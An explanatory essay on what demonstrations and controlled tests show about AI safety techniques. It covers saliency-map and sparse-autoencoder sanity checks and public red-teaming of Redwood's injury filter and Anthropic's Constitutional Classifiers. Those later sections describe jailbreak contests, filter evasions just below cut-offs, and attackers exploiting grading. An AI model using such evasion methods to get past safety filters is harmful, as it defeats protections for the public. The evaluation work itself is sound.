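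One proposed cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* makes a similar point about physics, where people who can follow what they observe assume that they also understand the underlying mechanism. In a demonstration, a viewer who has watched the filter block a request for a poison gas recipe knows what the filter did and may think he also knows why.

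Psychologists still disagree about why the ratings fall. The usual account is that trying to explain a zip shows people the gaps in their knowledge of zips. But in three preregistered studies, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that people who had tried to explain a zip also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Perhaps struggling to explain anything makes people more modest in general. If so, asking an audience to explain the filter would be an easy way to reduce overconfidence, but the size of the drop in their ratings would be weak evidence of how well they had understood the filter itself.

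None of these studies was about AI, but *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, studied people who build machine learning models. The researchers observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they used two popular tools that chart how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. The participants had to find common problems that the researchers had planted in the data and the model. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

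In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues measured how explanations affect decisions made with AI advice. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. They were advised by an AI system about as accurate as they were, and some also saw explanations for its recommendations. The advice improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

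Studies of language models have found much the same. In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2025) found that longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

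An explanation that is equally likely to accompany a right answer and a wrong one should not change a reader's belief about whether the answer is right, but participants in these experiments changed their beliefs anyway. The results on sources and contradictions are more encouraging because they suggest that people use details that distinguish good answers from bad ones when those details are visible.

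### What changes when the reader has the controls

The reader of an interactive explainer chooses the input, so the author cannot run ten cases and show only the best. A suspicious reader can also try the case that worries her, which a fixed set of examples might not include.

A test that the reader chooses herself may still be weak. Suppose a filter's developer puts the real filter and the real chatbot on a web page, and a reader with no experience of jailbreaks types in ten attempts. The chatbot would refuse most amateur attempts even without a filter, so suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of getting no harmful answer if the filter is useless and a 99% chance if it works. Ten clean results have a likelihood ratio of (0.99 / 0.9)^10, or about 2.6, and would raise her belief that the filter works from 20% to about 39%. That is far weaker evidence than ten passes on jailbreaks that the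 developer chose in advance. She will probably feel more than 39% sure, because she thought of every attempt herself.

Whoever builds an interactive demonstration still chooses the model, the task and the range of the controls. TensorFlow Playground, a well-known explainer by Daniel Smilkov, Shan Carter and colleagues, trains a real neural network in the reader's browser. The reader can add layers, change the learning rate and watch the network learn to separate orange dots from blue ones. But the network has at most six hidden layers of eight units, and it trains only on small patterns of points on a plane. It teaches how training works very well, but readers can't learn from it whether a safety technique works on a chatbot. Transformer Explainer, released in 2024, runs an actual language model in the browser and lets the reader type any text, but the model is GPT-2, which OpenAI released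 in 2019. The same caution applies when researchers adjust a chatbot's inner workings and let visitors try it.

Some interactive pages don't run a model while the reader is using them. A large model is too slow or expensive to run for every visitor, so the author computes the results beforehand and the controls select from a stored set. Suppose the filter's page offered a menu of 200 requests with stored answers. The reader could choose only among cases the developer had already seen, which would bring back the selection that interactivity was supposed to remove. An honest author can reduce this problem by saying how he chose the 200 requests and what he left out.

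The range of a slider matters in a similar way. If a filter starts to block ordinary medical questions at a cut-off of 0.25, but the slider runs only from 0.3 to 0.7, the reader never sees the settings where the trade-off between missed harm and needless refusal is steep. She may conclude that it is gentle throughout.

### What demonstrations do well

*Communicating with Interactive Articles* (2020), by Fred Hohman, Matthew Conlen and colleagues, is the fullest case for teaching interactively, and draws on research in education, data visualisation and journalism. One of its best-supported suggestions is to ask readers for a prediction before showing them the answer. The *New York Times* did this by having readers draw the line they expected on a chart, then drawing the real one over it. Making a prediction and seeing how far off it was helps people remember the data. It also counters the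 illusion of explanatory depth, because readers who have committed to a guess can't mistake recognising the answer for having known it.

Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that an interactive article takes more time and a wider range of skills to produce than a static one, and that authors need better evidence about when the interaction is worth the extra work. Their evidence is also about how well readers learn, and a reader can learn from an excellent explainer exactly how a bad technique works.

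Building a demonstration also helps the builder, because he has to make a vague idea precise enough to program. The filter's developer may say that it responds to the purpose of a request. To demonstrate this, he has to choose a score, a cut-off and a rule for requests with two purposes, such as a chemistry teacher's question about a dangerous reaction. If he can't write the rule, he has found a problem with his idea before spending money on an experiment.

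Demonstrations also raise questions that nobody had thought to ask. The crash in California exposed the treated fuel to airflow over the wings and fuselage that no one had tested, and sent fuel into the lower part of the cabin structure. The FAA's researchers then ran further tests on their spillage rig. According to Hayduk, 97% of the sensors on the aircraft's structure, seats, dummies and fittings were active at impact, so engineers studying crash survival got a great deal of data even though the crash was a disaster for the fuel's supporters.

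The same flight showed that two things were possible. Nobody had successfully flown a four-engine jet by remote control before, or flown an aircraft on the anti-misting fuel alone. Earlier test flights had used it in one engine and ordinary fuel in the others. This time all four engines ran normally for the nine minutes before impact, which was enough to show that an airliner could fly on the fuel.

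Researchers who design computer interfaces accept demonstrations as evidence. David Ledo and colleagues, in *Evaluation Strategies for HCI Toolkit Research* (2018), analysed 68 papers about toolkits, which are sets of components that other people use to build interfaces. They found four ways of evaluating a toolkit: demonstrating what it can make, studying people who use it, measuring its technical performance, and checking it against accepted design principles. Demonstration was the most common. It suits toolkits because the main claim for a toolkit is often that it makes certain things possible to build, and building them shows that it does.

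As a condition of accepting demonstrations, Ledo and colleagues want researchers to say why they chose their examples and what each one shows about the toolkit. A researcher can rebuild well-known applications to show that the toolkit supports them, build new ones to show what it adds, or work systematically through a range of designs to show how many kinds it can produce. But examples made by a toolkit's creators can't show that anyone else could make them. To show that, the creators have to watch other people try. The filter's developer could meet the same conditions by attaching his filter to several different chatbots and explaining why he picked those. That would show that the filter can run on more than one system, but he would still have to measure how many harmful answers it stops on each.

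## What happened when demonstrated interpretability methods met controlled tests?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. It matters for safety because developers want to know why a model gives its answers, not just whether the answers look acceptable. Researchers have often presented their methods through striking pictures or websites where visitors browse a network's inner parts and see which texts activate them. Since 2018, other researchers have compared several of the best-known methods with simple baselines and null models. Some of the most persuasive results changed surprisingly little when the network, or part of the method, was random.

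### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an image mattered to a network's prediction. If a network labels a photograph "junco", a small bird, the map might light up the bird and leave the branches dark. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the network's score for "junco" would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

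A saliency map that clearly outlines the bird suggests that the network relied on the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how often such an outline would appear even without what the network had learned. They replaced the weights (the numbers set by training) of Inception v3, a widely used image network, with random ones. They started at the output end and worked through 17 blocks, redrawing the maps after each, until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers while keeping the rest intact.

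The plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps together, barely changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled. With integrated gradients, the bird's shape was still visible after they had scrambled several blocks, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the label no longer matched those in the original map. Someone comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed this change.

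In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on a set of handwritten digits and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. The network did no better than chance on new digits, yet its Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted most of each digit. The researchers point out that an explanation of medical scans that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

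A classical edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network, produced strikingly similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues showed why for a single-layer network. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern differs between edges and plain regions even when the weights are random. Because objects have edges, such a map will usually trace the object that the viewer already expected the network to use. A neat outline from Guided Backpropagation is therefore about as likely to come from a network that has learned nothing as from one that has learned about birds, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

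This failure depended on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps then highlighted whichever object determined the label, and looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. So Guided Backpropagation can reveal information about a network, but a photograph with one obvious subject is a poor test of whether it does.

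Passing the randomisation test is also limited evidence. A program that converted a network's weights into a pattern of dots would pass, because it would give a different picture for every network, but it would explain nothing. Adebayo and colleagues offered the test as a check to run before relying on a method, and researchers still use it that way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to its own new method and reported that the maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised.

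### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are a more recent method, used mostly on language models. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list. An activation is then the sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by a strength.

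A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the directions and strengths from the sums. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength z for each of m features, where m is typically 16 to 64 times the length of the list:

z = f(Wx + b)

Training sets the numbers in W and b, and the function f turns most of the strengths into zeros. The second half, the decoder, has a direction d for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to produce x̂, a reconstruction of the original activation:

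x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here c is a constant list of numbers, also learned. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over many millions of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activation by using thousands of features at once, and the individual features could be meaningless. Some newer designs directly limit the number of active features instead.

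To find out what a feature means, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and have a language model write a short description. Websites such as Neuronpedia let visitors browse the features with their descriptions and example texts.

The training formula doesn't refer to meaning, so an autoencoder can learn features that don't match the model's concepts. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) because the model has stored one concept along (1, 0) with strength 2 and another along (0, 1) with strength 1. An autoencoder with those two features reconstructs the activation perfectly and has a penalty of 3λ. An autoencoder with a single feature of length 1 pointing towards (2, 1) also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a strength of √5, so its penalty is only about 2.24λ. If the two concepts occur together often enough, training will favour the single feature, which corresponds to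 neither concept. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether real autoencoders find the directions that a model uses.

### Golden Gate Claude and simpler ways to steer

In May 2024 Anthropic publicly demonstrated the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its chatbots. Its researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on the model and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They held this feature at a high strength, whatever the user typed, and briefly let anyone talk to the result, "Golden Gate Claude". Its replies included references to the bridge in conversations about unrelated subjects, and statements that it was the bridge.

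This was good evidence that the model had a feature related to the bridge. The researchers changed one feature and the chatbot's behaviour changed as they would expect from the feature's label, which would have been very unlikely if the feature had nothing to do with the bridge. Visitors also typed their own questions, so Anthropic could not select the inputs. But Anthropic chose the feature from millions, and the demonstration had no baseline. Anyone can make a chatbot talk constantly about a bridge by asking it to. Changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations is called steering. To know whether steering is useful, a developer needs to compare it with asking and check how it affects the rest of the answer.

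In October 2024, Anthropic published an evaluation of feature steering that used social bias as its test case. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, cite it among several studies that found that stronger steering gives more control over the model but damages its other abilities. Their experiment added the missing baselines. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of autoencoder features for two Gemma models and tried to make the models include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions.

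Another language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so an answer that talked only about the bridge and ignored the question scored 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half, so a badly chosen strength does not explain why the autoencoders lost.

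They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher rating than a text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
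| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest steering methods, averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. It did better than the autoencoders on both tasks, though prompting the model worked better than any form of steering.

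The detection scores suggest that the labels caused at least part of the trouble. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoders often did contain a good detector, but the published label had pointed to a different feature. The researchers acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Better labels might not be enough, though, because the features that detected concepts well were slightly worse at steering. The detection task may also be easier than finding concepts in ordinary writing, because a language model wrote the texts that contained the concepts, and a program that merely counted words scored 0.914.

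In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised procedure, autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA. This supports the view that the original comparison used the wrong features. But using supervision gives up some of the method's appeal, which was that an autoencoder finds concepts without it. LoRA also scored well below simply asking the model in the original results. Autoencoders may do better on narrower tasks. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which autoencoders gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in its code.

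None of these comparisons tests whether a method can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which is the use many researchers care about most. A prompt or a difference in means can only target a concept that someone has already named. Features can only serve discovery if the model actually uses them.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, two numbers that researchers working on a real model would not know.

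The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always giving the average activation, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The researchers compared this measure with recovery, which they measured by finding the learned direction closest to each true one.

When the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. One of the three, BatchTopK, came close to only three of the 3,200 true directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The same three designs recovered between 7% and 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common.

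The exception was TopK, which recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common and 43% when they were not. For each activation, TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies its limit across a whole batch of activations, so some can use more features than others. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter rule leaves training less room to settle on a different set of features. TopK's success shows that recovery is possible, at least in a simple artificial setting. But when the features were not equally common, an autoencoder that found 43% of them explained the same share of the variance as one that found 7%, so a researcher could not use explained variance to tell the two apart.

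For real activations, the researchers built three baselines by freezing or constraining part of the autoencoder during training. The first kept the decoder's directions fixed at their random starting values. The second let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The third froze the encoder's weights at random values, so training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which features became active.

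They scored the autoencoders on three more tests. For interpretability, a language model read up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and described what they had in common. A second model then used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the feature. For probing, they picked the single feature that best separated texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measured how accurately it identified the property. For editing, they copied feature strengths from one subject to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris, and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

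In the headline results, the best baseline on each test scored very close to the fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The table gives separate scores for one design, BatchTopK, on the layer the researchers studied most, the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version of the autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
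|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every test, and the one that did best on probing did worst on editing. Choosing the best of the three baselines for each test favours the baselines, just as showing only the best of several trials favours a developer. Across two models, three layers and two designs, with three training runs for each version, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

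The results still weaken the case for treating these scores as evidence that an autoencoder found real features. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing, so an autoencoder with random directions achieved nearly nine-tenths of the trained one's improvement over guessing. Much of this probably comes from picking the best of 73,728 features for each property, since some of that many will match by chance. At a deeper layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test could hardly distinguish between them there.

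A defender of autoencoders can reply that the baselines are only partly random. In all of them either the encoder or the decoder learned freely, and the baseline that did best on interpretability and editing learned in both halves. Its directions can be useful without lining up exactly with true features, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a direction being able to line up exactly with a given true feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit left room for a great deal of learning. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which cuts the 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score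 fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. With directions that could not move at all, it was 0.55.

The experiment on real models is therefore stronger evidence against the tests than against the features. If an autoencoder with badly restricted directions can score 0.87 on interpretability, a score of 0.90 doesn't show whether the features are real. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method. They go further with TopK. Because partly frozen versions of it also did nearly as well on real activations, they conclude that it succeeded on artificial data because the setting was simple. That may be right, but tests that can't distinguish real features from false ones would give the same result even if TopK had found real ones.

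Another way to check features is to train a second autoencoder and see whether it finds the same ones. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens with a reference version trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with the smaller amounts, and several other scores varied with no clear pattern. The features differed much more. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. A match doesn't prove that a feature is real, because both autoencoders could be wrong. But if a feature disappears when researchers repeat the training with less data, they have less reason to treat it as part of the model.

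### Dead salmons and null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose title refers to a brain scan that found signs of emotion in a dead fish, argues that the whole field needs checks of this kind. Its equivalent of the dead fish is BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights in place of the learned ones. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and found some nominally significant correlations with whether the review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

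Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's success is a different problem, because the probe really can predict sentiment. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a classifier can learn to recognise the activations that "terrible" produces. It would be a mistake to conclude from the probe's success that the network itself works out the sentiment.

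To avoid this mistake, the paper runs the same analysis on many random copies of the network and compares the results. If B is the number of copies, and k is the number on which the probe does at least as well as on the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. In a larger experiment with 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

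Some claims held up in the comparison. Earlier researchers found that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and took this as a sign that the model contains something like a map. The paper repeated the analysis on a small model, Pythia-160M. Much of the geographical information was already in the word representations before the model processed them. By the final layers, though, probes clearly worked better on the trained model than on copies with random weights in the processing layers, so training those layers had added something.

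The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. Estimation error covers results that vary with the data or the random starting point, as well as failures to correct for multiple tests. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. In a claim mismatch, the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, as with the sentiment probe. Non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem, means several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

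The paper illustrates non-identifiability with a very small network. Units A and B each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and may conclude that A is the mechanism. Another who switches off A will conclude the same about B. Comparing the trained network with a random one would not expose the error, because both explanations describe the trained network's behaviour perfectly. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 would expose it, because the output becomes 1, which an explanation based only on B can't account for. In a large network, finding the right intervention is much harder, because researchers don't know in advance where the spare pathways are.

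Researchers can choose among several null models, depending on the claim. Randomising the whole network tests whether training mattered at all, and randomising one block tests whether that block did. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe would do if there were nothing to find. Many of these checks take little compute because they don't require retraining the model. The partly frozen autoencoders apply the same idea by restricting the interpretability tool and leaving the language model unchanged.

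The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, not test them. This is probably the best defence of feature browsers. A researcher who notices that a feature responds to flattery has a new idea to test, and if the idea is wrong she has wasted only one experiment. The defence depends on somebody running that experiment, and on trained autoencoders suggesting better ideas than partly random ones. Readable descriptions can't establish the second condition, because Korznikov and colleagues found features in their partly random baselines with descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A direct comparison would take equal numbers of suggestions from both kinds of autoencoder, hide their origin from the people testing them, and count how many prove correct.

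## When does an interactive demonstration become a test?

An interactive demonstration can provide evidence about whether a safety technique works if it invites visitors to make the technique fail. A feature browser only lets them look around. The strength of the evidence depends on who tries, how hard they try, and whether anyone records the unsuccessful attempts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Anthropic have each invited the public to try to break a filter, and in both cases the most reassuring results came before the strongest attacks.

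### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood wanted to find out whether training could make an AI system reliable enough never to fail catastrophically, and used injuries in stories as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the task. The system reads three sentences of a story and has to add a fourth that introduces no new injury. A language model trained on fan fiction proposes a sentence, and a smaller model, the filter, scores how likely it is to involve an injury. If the score is above a cut-off, the system discards the sentence and tries another.

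During the project, Redwood opened a public page called "Talk To Filtered Transformer", where visitors typed the start of a story and saw each proposed sentence with its score. Redwood wanted a filter so good that nobody could find a story opening with a noticeable chance of leading to an injury. Any visitor who found such an opening would show that the filter fell short of this worst-case goal, so a public page was a sensible place to test it.

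The page was less useful for measuring the filter's reliability. One visitor reported getting violent sentences with low scores within a few minutes but could not reproduce them later. The report button did not confirm that a report had gone through. At first, Redwood also did not count a miss against the filter if the story-writing model itself seemed not to understand that the sentence implied an injury, though the researchers said they were unsure about this rule.

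Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* is an outsider's account of trying Redwood's tools. The blogger managed to write a description of a nuclear explosion that scored 0.75%, just below the 0.8% cut-off. He also noticed that the only sentence to pass, among those proposed for one action scene, was an author's note to readers. This sort of evasion could easily go unnoticed in an average quality score.

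To improve the filter, the researchers trained it on nearly 19,000 snippets from attacks. Contractors wrote some by hand, a language model paraphrased those, and contractors then produced more with a software tool that helped them find failures. The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary snippets from the training data, so that filters trained with and without attacks would have the same number of examples.

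| Measure | Before training on attacks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in sampled text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The sampled text consisted of 100,033 new snippets, of which people labelled 2,447 injurious. The filter missed about one in a thousand of the injurious snippets, but it had done equally well before it had seen any attacks. The low miss rate was largely due to a very cautious cut-off of about 0.2%, which also rejected around a quarter of the harmless snippets. Random sampling therefore couldn't show whether the extra training had helped.

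The contractors' sessions could serve as a test. Each day, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned contractors to a version of the filter without telling them which it was, and other contractors checked that successful attacks really involved injuries. The doubling of the time needed to find a successful attack, to 26 minutes, is probably real, at least for attacks of this kind, but that is still very short for a system that is never supposed to fail.

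These times also show that a casual visitor learns little by failing to break such a filter. If failures turn up at a steady rate and the visitor is as skilled as the contractors, she has a 68% chance of finding nothing in ten minutes with the tool when the filter is the trained one, and a 46% chance when it is the original. Finding nothing in ten minutes therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 in favour of the trained version, compared with about 10 for finding nothing in an hour.

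In its first announcement of the results, Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original filter by random sampling would cost about $10,000 in labelling, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. A reader pointed out that this compared a deliberate search with no search. The natural baseline was a contractor without the tool. When Redwood later ran that comparison, the tool only reduced the time to find a failure from 20 minutes to 13.

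After the paper was published, a member of the team looked for a blatant failure and found one in about 40 minutes. The text stated that a character had died violently, and the filter gave it a 0.10% chance of involving an injury. This shows that the filter could miss an obvious injury, but he wrote the final sentence himself, so it doesn't show that the story-writing model would have proposed it. The contractors had mostly produced borderline cases because Redwood had asked them to get the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text.

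The team then said its first announcement had been too positive in tone and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. But it did not think it had a clean negative result, because its own choices might explain the failure. For example, the filter was a small model, and the researchers had updated it only once while collecting attacks with the final tool. In a later check with the cut-off at 50%, the filter still let through more than 99% of the attacks from that tool that the team had kept out of training. Because the filter had learned so little from the attacks, its failure is weak evidence about whether the same approach would work when done well.

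### Anthropic's prototype

Like the imagined filter, the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* protect a chatbot. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of both. Anthropic then used the examples to train two classifiers, one to screen what users type and one to screen the reply as the chatbot writes it. The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field.

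Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part over two months. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if its score for harmful detail was at least half that of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Anthropic estimated the total effort at about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warned that relying on participants' own reports may have inflated the estimate. Its headline figure is the more cautious "over 3,000 hours".

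The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which few users would tolerate. The scores were also hard to interpret, because the most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading instead of getting around the filters. This suggests the filters were stronger than the scores implied.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the success criterion on his blog because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic required answers to all of them, reasoning that a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. Its paper uses a simple model in which the steps are independent and equally difficult. The chance of getting a detailed answer at each step is 60%, a figure taken from the paper's most successful participant.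 At that rate, someone who needs ten detailed answers will get them all only 0.6% of the time.

Four reports succeeded on the hardest of the real questions, and more than 30 on the easiest. An attacker who already knows most of the steps may need only one answer. Willison's objection is therefore right about the broader claim that the filters keep dangerous information from users, but a test for universal jailbreaks can still be a fair test of the narrower claim. Anthropic published enough detail for readers to apply his standard. Nine reports got at least half of the unguarded model's detail on more than six questions, but none matched all of it on more than five.

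### The public demo

Anthropic then built an updated version that refused far fewer harmless requests. It tested 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks on a version of Claude with and without the new filters. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

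This comparison had a proper baseline and supports a claim about the average across jailbreaks like those 10,000. But the prompts were fixed, whereas human attackers can change their approach after seeing what the filters block. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try this on the guarded chatbot, with the goal of getting it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one at each level. The company's post on the demo, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort.

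Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal, another borderline, and the other two outside the contest's definition of universal. If the demo had ended after five days, it would not have shown that the filters could be beaten at every level. On the third day, Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 for passing every level and $20,000 for doing so with a universal jailbreak. The money may have attracted more effort, or people may have needed a few more days.

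The prototype survived a longer attack than the demo, but this is poor evidence that Anthropic weakened the filters by making them more practical. If testers find a universal jailbreak about once every 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The two groups also faced different questions and prizes, and only the demo's participants could have their answers graded immediately.

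Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from an unguarded model and checking whether the two shared enough detail. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. These refusals could have hidden some successes, but Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions, and most people who ran into the problem submitted again. The company also regraded the submissions of the two participants who had stopped one level short. Deciding which of the four winning jailbreaks were universal was a bigger judgement, and Anthropic was judging its own product. It reported all four, so a reader who prefers a looser definition can count two or four.

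Anthropic points out that its demo was easier to beat than a real system in two ways. Participants learned quickly whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in real use it could investigate users who kept setting them off and fix the weaknesses. But the demo was less demanding than real use in other ways, because the most dangerous attackers may have more time, money and expertise than contest entrants, and they would not reveal what they had found for a $20,000 prize.

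### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, compares four versions of the filters, each tested through a programme that paid outsiders for successful attacks. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This partly addresses Willison's objection, because an attack no longer has to get every question answered to count.

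| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single filter that reads question and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

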